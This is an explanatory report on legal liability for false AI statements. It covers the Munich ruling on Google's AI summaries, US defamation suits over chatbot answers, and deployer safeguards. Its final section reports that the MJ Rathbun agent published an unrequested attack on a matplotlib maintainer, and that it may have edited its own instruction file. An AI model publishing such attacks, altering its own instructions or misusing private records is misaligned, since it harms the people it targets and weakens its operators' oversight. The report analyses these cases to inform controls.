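Once the summary had mixed up the companies, it could attribute an accusation against one to another. The mix-up also led to a new accusation, that the publisher used aliases to avoid identification. The first summary listed the unrelated companies' names as examples, which made the model's confusion look like evidence of the publisher's dishonesty.

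Other accusations probably came from the publishers' real customers. Google submitted reviews and forum posts in which people complained about paid subscriptions that never arrived, unjustified payment reminders, poor customer service, and changes of name and web address. A reader who had seen some of these complaints would have found the rest of the summary easier to believe.

The search was also a loaded question because it contained the word "scam". The Hamm court had left open whether a company is responsible when such a question provokes a false answer. In Munich, Google's own software had suggested the word, and the court held that the dispute was about the answer, not the query.

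### Why the summary was Google's own statement

Under German law, a court can order a company to stop making an unlawful statement even if the company was not at fault. A company that helps to spread somebody else's unlawful statement has narrower duties. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice put search engines in this second group, so they have to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot investigate their claims, and that people could not make sensible use of the web without search engines.

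LG München I found that neither reason applied to the summaries. Google could check a summary against its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can navigate the web with a list of links alone. A 2013 federal court decision on autocomplete did not help Google either. That decision required operators to act only on harmful search suggestions they knew about, but the summary answered a question rather than just suggesting one.

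The Munich court treated the answer as Google's own for two reasons. The summary reworded and restructured the results, with an opening "Yes", a list of warning signs and advice on what to do. "Above all", the court said, the summary contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publishers and the other firms.

The first reason would cover almost any AI summary, even an accurate one, while the second covers only summaries that go beyond their sources. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares the Munich ruling with a trademark case that a Berlin court decided differently four days later. In the Berlin case, Google's summaries had named sellers of cheaper imitations of a company's perfumes, but they stayed largely within the search results and included a link for each statement. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks in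 its own commercial communication. The rulings are compatible because trademark law and the law on reputation apply different tests, but the Berlin decision suggests that a faithful summary may still count as a search result.

The second reason is also stronger because, without it, the publishers would have had no one to sue over a false accusation that anyone could read. They could not have sued the law firm, which had never accused them of anything. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could have left the summary up, because nobody can tell at first glance whether two companies are connected.

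Google also couldn't rely on the protection for hosts in the EU's Digital Services Act. A host, such as a forum or video site, stores material that its users supply. It is not liable for illegal material unless it knows about it and fails to act quickly. The court held that Google did more than host material when it wrote a summary. It also noted that the Act lets national courts order even a protected host to end a violation. The protection would therefore probably matter more in a claim for damages, which the publishers did not make.

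The ruling does not establish that Google must check every summary before displaying it. The court considered that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but did not have to decide the point, because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected the idea that Google could ignore complaints about violations that were not obvious.

### Why the links did not help

Google argued that the links showed readers where the information came from, and that readers knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page. The summary made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the summary would be much less useful if readers had to check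 every link.

Some evidence suggests that many people stop at the summary. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when a summary appeared. The research doesn't show how many people would check a serious accusation before acting on it, but some would act without checking.

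The second summary stated that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" Medienverlag24. Even a careful reader who accepted this and then opened a lawyer's warning about a different business could easily have taken the warning as confirmation of the summary.

A clear warning next to the answer might have weakened the court's point about reliability, and at least one American court has given such warnings considerable weight. But readers would not have learned from a general warning about AI mistakes that these were two different companies.

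### Fact, opinion and free expression

German law protects the reputations of companies as well as people, but courts must weigh this protection against freedom of expression. The outcome depends partly on whether a statement is a factual claim, which evidence can prove or disprove, or an opinion. The court classed the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed facts with a judgment. Opinions get strong protection and usually need no justification, but this one relied mainly on the publisher's supposed connection to the other firms, which the court treated as untrue.

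The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm, not a person, had formed the opinion of the publishers, and it saw AI search mainly as a business activity. This fits poorly with the finding that the summary was Google's own statement. If Google is responsible for the words as their speaker, it could reasonably ask for a speaker's full protection, and newspapers also publish opinions for profit. The court would presumably reply that free expression protects people who have something to say. It could probably have decided the case on the false connection alone.

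The court required Google to prove the truth of factual claims that could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, such as claims that the publishers did not unlock digital content after payment and ignored written enquiries. Google's best evidence was the customer reviews, but the court did not accept anonymous posts as proof, and Google had not shown that any person or software had checked them.

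Google's summary presented complaints from reviews as established facts about the company and added material about other firms. A sentence such as "Several reviewers say they could not open digital issues they had paid for" would have been useful to someone considering a subscription and much easier for Google to defend.

Google also argued that the complaint showed no obvious violation, because it could not know whether the companies were connected. That would be a fair objection to a duty to accept every complaint at face value, but Google could have opened the article cited in its summary and seen no mention of the publishers. Its argument that the disputed text no longer appeared also failed, because Google, like the clinic, had not signed a promise backed by a penalty.

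### What the publishers lost, and the appeal

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, which concerned the summary's claim linking them to a debt collection agency. It did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to show it was false. Their sworn statement did not address the claim.

The publishers also asked the court to prohibit the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court refused because it found no such statement in either summary, only a conclusion that readers might draw. This appears to be a mistake, because the last sentence of the first summary, as LG München I reproduces it, describes a known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts, in almost the same words as the request. This probably makes little practical difference, because the order already prohibits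 the accusations of scams and dubious practices.

Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%. The order is an interim injunction, so the publishers had to make their case credible but did not have to prove it to the standard of a full trial. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Interim injunction cases cannot go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so the clinic's appeal may lead to a ruling there sooner than this dispute does.

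### A supplier with almost the same name

Most deployers do not run a search engine, but many use agents to summarise what the web or their own files contain about other firms. They cannot easily rely on the arguments that protect search engines, because nobody needs a company's purchasing agent to use the web. The Munich reasoning fits deployers less well in one respect, because the court stressed that only Google could influence its algorithms, and a deployer often uses another company's model. That difference would matter much less under the Hamm court's reasoning, which relied on the clinic's decision to run the chatbot.

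In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's AI agent writes a report on each new supplier. A buyer asks about Quillmere Valves Ltd, and the agent finds a news article about a fraud conviction at Quillmere Valve Services Ltd, an unrelated company. If the agent confuses the two companies in its report, the buyer may turn down an honest supplier, which will probably never learn why. The accusation spreads if the buyer forwards the report to another firm. Even a report that only colleagues read can count as publication in some countries, although the law often gives honest internal warnings more protection than public ones.

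The manufacturer's own supplier file is not necessarily safer. If an employee saved the article in the wrong folder, the agent will find it under the honest supplier's name.

### Matching the source to the company

The agent should therefore identify the company before it summarises anything. A register number works better than a name because companies with similar names have separate register entries. In Germany the agent also needs the name of the court that keeps the register, since different courts can issue the same number. German businesses generally have to publish both, along with an address, in a legal notice on their websites, so these details are fairly easy to collect.

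The software then looks for the same details in each source and decides what the agent may use.

| What the source contains | Conclusion | What the agent may report |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's register number | Same company | The accusation, with its source |
| Another company's register number | Different company | Nothing from this source about the supplier |
| A similar name and the same town | Unclear | No accusation until a person has checked |
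| Only a brand or shop name | Unclear until the software finds the owner | Depends on who owns the brand |

The third row is strict because similar names are weak evidence. Suppose five companies, including the supplier, have names close to the one in an article, and the article is equally likely to be about any of them. The odds that it concerns the supplier are 1 to 4. The article also mentions the supplier's town. If 90% of articles about the supplier would mention that town, but only 2% of articles about the others would, this detail multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.02, or 45, which makes them 11.25 to 1, a probability of about 92%. That is accurate enough for a mailing list, but it would attach about one fraud accusation in twelve to the wrong company.

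Because news articles rarely print register numbers, the strict rule would require a person to check many accurate reports. The rule can also help real fraudsters, some of whom close one company and open another to escape their reputation. An agent that treats every new register number as a new business would miss them. It should be able to report a connection between two companies, but only if a source states it. If Google had applied this condition, the words "also known as" should not have appeared.

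### Withholding accusations without a source

Matching companies does not help if the model then adds something the sources do not contain. The software should accuse a company of fraud, another crime or insolvency only if a source passage makes that accusation about that company. As with the doctors' titles, the software has to check whom the passage is about, because the lawyer's article probably mentioned the unexpected bills in a warning about somebody else.

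Applying this rule to every sentence would block too many correct answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that 91% of Google's summaries answered correctly with the Gemini 3 model, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. About half of all the answers (0.91 × 0.56) were therefore correct but unsupported, and a strict rule would have blocked them. Neither figure measures how often the summaries confuse one company with another. A deployer could measure this by asking its agent about pairs of companies with similar names, only one of which has a bad record.

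When the agent finds no accusation against the right company, it could reply that it found no reports of fraud about the company with that register number, and name the sources it searched. Saying "This supplier is trustworthy" would be another unsupported claim.

If a company complains about a mix-up, the deployer can record that the two register numbers belong to unrelated businesses and have the software check every later draft against that record. Deleting the summary is not enough, because the model may write a similar one the next day. The deployer also needs a complaints address that someone reads. The publishers first wrote to the wrong address at Google, and it took them a day to find out.

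## Starbuck v. Google and the American defamation suits

The Munich publishers won an injunction without showing that anyone at Google was at fault. A well-known person who sues for defamation in the United States has to prove much more, including what particular people at the company knew. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court allowed such a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, to go ahead. He alleges that Google's AI products invented sex crimes, convictions and a shooting and attributed them to him.

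The opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) settles very little about AI. Google had asked the court to dismiss the suit before either side gathered evidence, and at that stage a judge treats the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Judge Adams did not have to decide whether it can.

### Two years of complaints

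Starbuck first complained in December 2023, after learning that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini system, and two weeks later Starbuck complained on X again. The employee then wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had handed in her resignation.

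Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both letters reached its legal department. The 22 answers he is suing over came later, between 14 August and 17 October. Nine concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Four place him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and four give him a criminal record, in one case for shooting a man in the leg. The rest contain other accusations, ranging from stalking to pretending to have served in the military. Two of the 22 mention an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not claim that any of these statements is true.

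PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025) reports that Starbuck sued in October 2025 for $15 million, and that a Google spokesperson replied that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors the company had addressed in 2023. That reply applies to the start of the dispute but not to the 22 answers, which all date from 2025. Starbuck had already settled a similar suit against Meta and went on to advise the company on AI bias.

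### What he has to prove

To prove defamation under Delaware law, a plaintiff must show that a statement was defamatory, referred to the plaintiff, reached a third party (publication) who could understand its defamatory meaning, and caused injury. The plaintiff must also show some degree of fault. For a private person, negligence is generally enough.

A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, roughly by publishing it despite serious doubts. Despite its name, the term does not mean spite. The US Supreme Court set this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A plaintiff must eventually prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Both sides accepted for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure.

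To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, however, Starbuck only had to show that he could conceivably win. Federal courts apply a somewhat stricter standard and require a plausible claim.

### Who read the 22 answers

Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received which answer. He had mentioned his children and colleagues in general terms, and two people who approached him in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group was discussing whether to support his business causes. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a member of the group had found a Google AI "biography" of him, and the woman asked him whether so many women had really accused him. The other person believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot.

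Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's own claim that it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Google answered that he could not call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on its output. Adams replied that the figure might be accurate, in which case people other than Starbuck had received false statements about him. She inferred that some of them had received the 22 answers.

That inference would be fairly safe for a newspaper, which prints the same article for every reader, but a chatbot generates a new answer each time and may show it to only one person. If Starbuck typed the questions himself, nobody else may have seen those answers, and a false statement made only to its subject does not count as published. Adams acknowledged that this question remains open. The riot claim looks strongest, because the chatbot repeated it on four days in August and a stranger said he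 had read it on Google AI. For the other claims, Starbuck will probably need Google's records of what it showed to whom, if Google still has them.

On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applied and required proof of harm. Delaware recognises *defamation per se*, under which some accusations are so serious that the plaintiff need not prove a financial loss. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm and Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family. He pointed to death threats and to the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator.

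### Whose knowledge counts

A court can ask what a newspaper's reporters and editors knew because they read an article before it appears, but nobody at Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that actual malice concerns what the company knew, not what the AI knew. The plaintiff must "bring home" that knowledge, as Adams put it, to the people in the company responsible for the publication.

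Starbuck's best evidence is therefore his own complaints. Adams thought it possible that the two letters listed the statements in the lawsuit and reached the people who oversee the chatbot's output, and that those people could have acted but did not. She had not seen the letters because neither side had filed them. Google argued that its legal department was not responsible for the output. Adams would not accept that without evidence, because managing such a system is a team effort.

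The contents of the letters could decide much of the case. If they mentioned the Capitol riot, Google will find it hard to explain why the chatbot repeated that claim four times afterwards. But if the chatbot first invented the shooting in October, a letter from August could not have warned Google about it. Starbuck would then have to argue that if a company knows its system keeps inventing crimes about a man, it is reckless about the next one it invents. This argument seems reasonable after several complaints about the same person. It would be much weaker if it rested only on the fact that all language models make mistakes, because then every developer would be reckless about everything its model wrote.

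Adams also noted that the chatbot allegedly made up sources, and courts have treated invented sources as a sign of malice. In the older cases, a human writer invented the source and so knew that the story was false. A model can invent a source without anyone at the company knowing, so the made-up sources help Starbuck only if someone at Google had learned about them.

The requirement could become harder to apply if companies run without people. Claims Journal (2026) reports that, less than two weeks before the ruling, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give autonomously run firms corporate personhood. If such a firm defamed a public figure, there might be no person whose state of mind a court could examine.

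### The chatbot's confession

Starbuck alleges that, besides giving the user count, the chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" designed to damage people whom Google's executives dislike politically, including him. Google asked the court to infer that manipulative prompts had produced this admission. Adams replied that, without evidence about what the system can do, she could not rule out that it understood its own programming and had described it correctly. She called the theory sensational but allowed it to count in Starbuck's favour for now.

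The Volokh Conspiracy calls these admissions "red herrings" and denies that they are evidence of the facts. That is the better view, because a chatbot could accurately report how many users had received false statements only if Google had connected it to records of other people's conversations and the false answers in them had already been identified. Without those records, the model can't infer the number, but it can produce an exact seven-digit figure as easily as a round one. The admission about bias is even less reliable. The model's training text may well contain accusations that Google is politically biased, and a user who keeps pressing the point can get a model to agree.

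The parties could test this by asking the same questions in 20 new conversations and checking whether the number stays the same. They could also ask about a person who does not exist. If the chatbot generates an admission that it spread lies about him to three million users, its admission about Starbuck has no value as evidence.

A screenshot can prove that a system made a false accusation or wrote a confession, but it can't prove that the confession is true. Companies investigating their own agents should be just as careful with the agents' explanations. An agent asked why it accused a supplier of fraud will usually give a fluent reason, but the saved prompt, retrieved passages and tool calls are much better evidence of what happened.

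### A journalist who did not believe it

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows that a plaintiff may gain little from surviving a motion to dismiss. Mark Walters, a radio host who comments on gun rights, sued in June 2023 after ChatGPT suggested to a journalist that he had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The Georgia court let the case proceed in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). Sixteen months later, after the parties had gathered evidence, OpenAI won without a trial.

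The journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists four facts that the court emphasised:

- ChatGPT warned the journalist that it could not access the document.
- OpenAI's terms warned that outputs might be inaccurate.
- The journalist had a copy of the real complaint.
- He quickly recognised the answer as a fabrication.

The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the answer as fact. Adams did not think that ruling helped Google so early in the case, because it relied on evidence about one particular reader. Delaware law also doesn't require that the reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory.

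Walters also lost on fault. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court rejected one of his negligence arguments because it would have made OpenAI liable without fault. The court also classed him as a public figure, at least on gun rights. He argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. This argument failed because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. Starbuck's letters may provide such evidence in his case.

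### Readers with no reason for doubt

James Keene's suit concerns statements about him in Google's search summaries. Keene went to prison on a drug charge in the 1990s and earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025 the summaries stated that he was serving a life sentence, and that one added that it was for murdering three women. Some of his friends and relatives saw these claims after searching for "Jimmy Keene net worth".

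The summaries cited Wikipedia, but the linked page did not contain the claims. The model may have confused Keene with Hall, since any account of Keene's life has to mention Hall. The page was about Keene, so checking that a source is about the right person would not have prevented the error, though it might have helped the Munich publishers. The software would have had to check which man each sentence described.

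On 14 September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed Keene's claims over three of the four summaries to proceed. The fourth had called him a convicted drug trafficker, which is much closer to the truth. Google argued that its summaries were only "starting points" and that users could check the link. According to the extracts in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Durkin answered that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants facts, "not AI work product", and would have no reason to open the link. He thought the citation made the summary look more reliable.

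The ruling carries somewhat more weight than the Delaware one because federal courts require a plausible claim, but it too came before any evidence was presented. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he must prove actual malice because he is a limited public figure, and that Google had not yet responded when the article appeared the next day. He alleges that Google apologised after each of his three complaints in 2025, but that a summary in June 2026 again described him as sentenced to life in prison.

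Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may find it easier than Starbuck to prove fault and financial loss. It alleges that Google published summaries falsely stating that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If the court treats the company as a private figure, proving negligence should be enough to recover ordinary damages. A company cannot suffer emotional distress, so the cancelled contracts matter more here than a financial loss does in Starbuck's case. Wolf River would still have to show that customers left because of the summary and not for another reason, such as price. Google moved the suit from state to federal court, according to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview*, from the legal publisher Mealey's.

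A Utah man named Murray makes a similar claim about invented allegations of sex crimes. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* quotes his complaint, in which he alleges that he lost clients and contracts and that people who heard his denial believed Google over him. If he can prove that, it will be harder to argue that nobody takes AI answers seriously.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a forum post can usually sue the author but not the forum. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create.

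In a discussion summarised in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. When Google sought dismissal in Delaware, it argued only about publication, malice and damages, so Adams did not rule on Section 230.

The defence looks weak where the model invented the accusation. If Wikipedia never claimed that Keene was serving a life sentence, there is no other author for him to sue. Google could argue that the model learned from other people's text, but human writers learn that way too. The defence would be stronger if an AI agent copied a customer's false review word for word and named the reviewer. Cases in between are harder, such as a summary that turns several complaints about late deliveries into a claim that a company cheats its customers. A court would have to decide how much rewriting makes the summary the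 service's own statement.

The defendants in all these suits both built the model and ran the product. A deployer that uses another company's model might try a different version of the defence. Because Section 230 also covers users of online services, it could argue that the developer's model provided the words. But the deployer wrote the system prompt, chose the documents and presented the answer under its own name, so it probably helped to create the content.

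### The supplier that nobody sued

In another version of the hypothetical Quillmere Valves case, the manufacturer is American, and its purchasing agent tells a company buyer that Quillmere "was sued for fraud last year". No such lawsuit exists. The buyer cancels an order, and the agent saves its report in the supplier file. A week later, a customer asks why a delivery is late. The agent finds the report and replies that the manufacturer is replacing Quillmere because of the fraud suit. This second message would pass a grounding check because the saved report supports it.

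| Element | Message to the buyer | Message to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Defamatory meaning | Yes, it suggests dishonesty in business | Yes |
| Refers to Quillmere | Yes, by name | Yes, by name |
| Publication | Depends on the state | Yes |
| Reader understands the accusation | Yes, the buyer cancels an order | Very probably |
| Fault | Probably negligence | Probably negligence, and easier to show |
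| Injury | The cancelled order | Any business the customer takes elsewhere |

It is uncertain whether telling the buyer counts as publication, because some states treat a message between employees as the company talking to itself. In other states, the protection for honest internal warnings might apply, since the buyer needs to know about a supplier's legal troubles. That reason doesn't extend to the customer, who only needed a delivery date.

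Quillmere is probably a private figure on this subject, so to prove fault it doesn't have to find an employee who knew the truth. It can argue that the manufacturer didn't take reasonable care when it let an agent send accusations to outsiders without checking court records. The manufacturer would need to show what tests and checks it had used, much as Air Canada could have done for its chatbot.

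Truth is a defence, but a literally true statement can still mislead. If somebody had sued Quillmere and lost, "was sued for fraud" would be true but misleading. The agent should therefore report a lawsuit only with the court, case number and outcome, all taken from the court's records, and should never treat its own earlier reports as evidence. The second message was easy to avoid, since "We have changed suppliers and expect to deliver on the 14th" would have answered the customer's question.

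### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer is easy to add, and one helped OpenAI against Walters, but it was only one of the facts in that case, and the journalist had other good reasons for doubt. In the Starbuck and Keene cases, the judges declined to consider Google's disclaimers at that stage because the complaints did not mention them and nobody had established what users saw. Keene's lawyer had run test searches that allegedly showed no warning. A deployer that wants to rely on a disclaimer should keep dated records of its wording, where it appeared on the screen and who received it.

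The greater harm is to the product. Google describes search as a way to find "relevant and reliable information", as Durkin noted, so it cannot easily tell a court that users should not believe the results. The manufacturer using the purchasing agent has the same problem, because it wants its buyers to act on the agent's reports. A general warning would also be lost as soon as a buyer copied the accusation into an email. A specific note such as "No court record found for this claim" would be more useful, but software that can add such a note should usually withhold the accusation instead.

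### Correcting the answer after a complaint

A company that ignores a complaint takes a greater risk than one that never received it. Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that an AI company could be liable even under the actual malice standard if it learns that its software regularly produces specific false statements about someone and doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop them. Disclaimers would probably help little then, because the company would know about the particular falsehood as well as the general risk.

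The person who receives the complaint needs the power to change the system. Google replied to Starbuck on the day of his first post, but the employee who tried to help him could not. Keene received three apologies, but if his allegations are correct, the false statement came back a year later. Like the German clinic, the company needs to test a correction with many differently worded questions, and to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the search.

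Corrections take staff time, and some complaints will be dishonest, because a supplier that did commit fraud has an incentive to call the report a hallucination. The manufacturer should withhold the accusation while a person checks the court records, and restore it if the records support it. This is a modest amount of work for a few hundred suppliers, but a search engine that writes about millions of people would need many more staff, or would have to suspend a great deal of accurate information while it reviews complaints.

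### Blocking a name

The most drastic control is to stop the system from discussing a person at all. This can take effect within minutes, and nobody has to work out why the model keeps inventing crimes. For someone in Starbuck's position, it also has an advantage over correcting individual statements, because the next false accusation may be a new one.

But a filter on names has the same weaknesses as the clinic's keyword filter. A filter on "Starbuck" would also catch the coffee chain, while one on "Jimmy Keene" would miss "James Keene" and block other people called Jimmy Keene. It would also miss a question about "the man *Black Bird* is based on" unless the answer used his name. A block that worked would hurt Keene too, because he is an author and television producer whose career depends partly on people finding his story. Blocking names on request would also let politicians and executives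 remove accurate criticism along with invented claims.

The purchasing agent needs to use Quillmere's name to place orders and track deliveries, so a complete ban on mentioning the company would not work. A narrower block would stop it from linking Quillmere to crimes, lawsuits or insolvency until a person had approved the statement and its source. The software would have to recognise those subjects by meaning rather than by keyword, and it would still miss some accusations and delay some true warnings. The manufacturer could reasonably apply this block to messages leaving the company and let its own buyers see unconfirmed reports, clearly marked, when a large order is at stake.

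## An agent's published attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Apparently nobody had asked for the attack, whereas the false statements in the lawsuits against Google and OpenAI were answers to questions. An anonymous person, not a company, ran the agent as what they later called a "social experiment". The case still matters to companies because many of them let agents post, email or comment in public.

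### From a rejected change to a public post

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that the project requires a human to take part in every code contribution and show that they understand the changes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer for long periods with little supervision.

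The agent proposed replacing one function with a faster one in three places and reported that this cut the running time by 36%. Shambaugh closed the request because the project had reserved the task for human beginners. He had found the improvement himself, and he says that writing it up for a newcomer took him longer than making the change would have.

A follow-up post on the agent's blog, *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists what the agent did next. It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, and found at least seven accepted performance improvements. It then wrote the attack, posted it on its own website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The attack's main charge was hypocrisy, since the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh and refused a 36% one from an AI. That comparison leaves out the reason the task was reserved.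 The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent published an apology within days but left the attack online. Shambaugh told WTOP (*Are you ready for AI to defame you online*, 2026) that the attack was on the first page of Google results for his name a day after the agent posted it. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

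### What the operator said

The operator came forward about six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They say they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reactions, they told it to "act more professional".

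The agent's standing instructions were in SOUL.md, a file that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. The version the operator released calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". It doesn't mention attacking people. Its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole" and ends "Everything else is fair game". The first part arguably forbade the post.

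The agent could also edit this file. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added. They assumed the instructions had changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the agent's GitHub activity, which he found continued day and night for 59 hours. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period. This pattern makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could still have ordered the attack with one short message. No outsider has seen the agent's full logs, and the operator, who has reason to play down their part, may have altered the instructions before releasing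 them. It is also unclear which model wrote the post, since the operator switched between several.

Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little because the target suffers either way, but it matters a good deal when choosing controls. A block on publishing would have stopped an agent acting without direction, but an operator who wanted the attack would have removed the block.

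### Insult, opinion and false fact

Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but much of it probably was not defamatory in the legal sense, because a defamation claim normally requires a false statement of fact. The agent's posts mixed several kinds of statement.

| What the posts contained | Kind of statement | Could it be defamatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI had made it | Fact, and broadly true | No |
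| The project accepted his 25% speed-up but not the agent's 36% one | Fact that readers can check | Only if it is false or seriously misleading |
| He was guilty of "hypocrisy" and "prejudice" | Opinion about those facts | Usually not |
| The AI's contribution "threatened him" | Speculation about his feelings | Usually not, if readers can tell it is a guess |
| Invented details | False fact | Yes, if they damage his reputation |

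Calling a statement an opinion may not protect it from a defamation claim if it implies a damaging fact that readers cannot check. Readers who know why Shambaugh closed the request can decide for themselves whether he did so out of prejudice. But if the agent had written that nobody who knew about his last job would trust him, it would have implied a fact they could not check.

Shambaugh writes that the agent's posts contained "obvious factual hallucinations", and a defamation claim would have to start with these. But an invented detail about a speed test would hardly damage his reputation, unlike an invented dismissal for misconduct.

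Shambaugh would also need to find someone to sue. American courts allow claims against unnamed defendants and can order a website to hand over its records on an account, though these may contain only a disposable email address. If the operator were found, not having read the post would be a weak defense against a negligence claim. It might help the operator if the court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, because he would then have to prove actual malice.

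### Publishing rights

In a hypothetical case, a hotel chain lets an agent answer guests' reviews on a travel site and instructs it to defend the hotel's reputation. A guest complains about a dirty room. The agent looks up her bookings and replies in public that she has "demanded refunds at three of our hotels".

Each permission seems reasonable on its own, since the agent needs booking records to help guests and posting rights to answer reviews. Together they let the agent use a customer's private records against her. If she had asked for only one refund, the reply would also be false and possibly defamatory. Unlike Rathbun's operator, the hotel could not stay anonymous. Under the Hamm court's reasoning about the clinic's chatbot, the reply would probably count as the hotel's own.

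The hotel should therefore give the agent different rights depending on who will read the message.

| Where the agent writes | What it may do without approval |
|---|---|
| A draft for hotel staff | Write freely, using the booking records |
| A private email to a guest | Answer questions about that guest's own booking |
| A public reply to a review | Post a fixed message with a contact address |
| The hotel's website and social media | Nothing, because it has no access to the accounts |

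The software that sends the messages has to enforce these limits. Rathbun's instructions already included a rule against being unpleasant, which did not work. The agent used the same GitHub program to submit code, comment and publish its website. GitHub offers access keys that work only for chosen projects, so the operator could have let the agent submit code without letting it change a public site. The operator had asked for the blog mainly to follow the agent's work without receiving messages, and a private page would have done that too.

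But the agent could still have posted the same attack as a comment on the closed request, and it needed to be able to comment to discuss its code. A second rule that made the software refuse further comments once a maintainer closes a request would help. The hotel could likewise allow one automated reply per review. This would sometimes stop an agent from answering a fair follow-up question, but a member of staff could answer it instead.

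The company should also keep the agent from editing its own instructions, and save every version of them. Rathbun's operator could not tell who had written the instruction "Don't stand down". A dated history would have quickly shown who wrote it, and would help a company find out whether an employee or the agent itself had changed the agent's behaviour.

### Someone to complain to

During the dispute, the matplotlib maintainers could argue with the agent but had no way to contact its operator. The agent went on submitting code to other projects, and the operator left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identified and make their operators traceable and liable, and he wants platforms to be obliged to enforce those rules.

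An operator can sometimes be traced without being publicly named. When Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to come forward, he suggested that they send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove they controlled the account without revealing who they were. A platform could go further by verifying an operator's identity privately and disclosing it only under a court order. But this would burden honest people with good reasons for anonymity, and a dishonest operator could avoid it by presenting the agent as a human.

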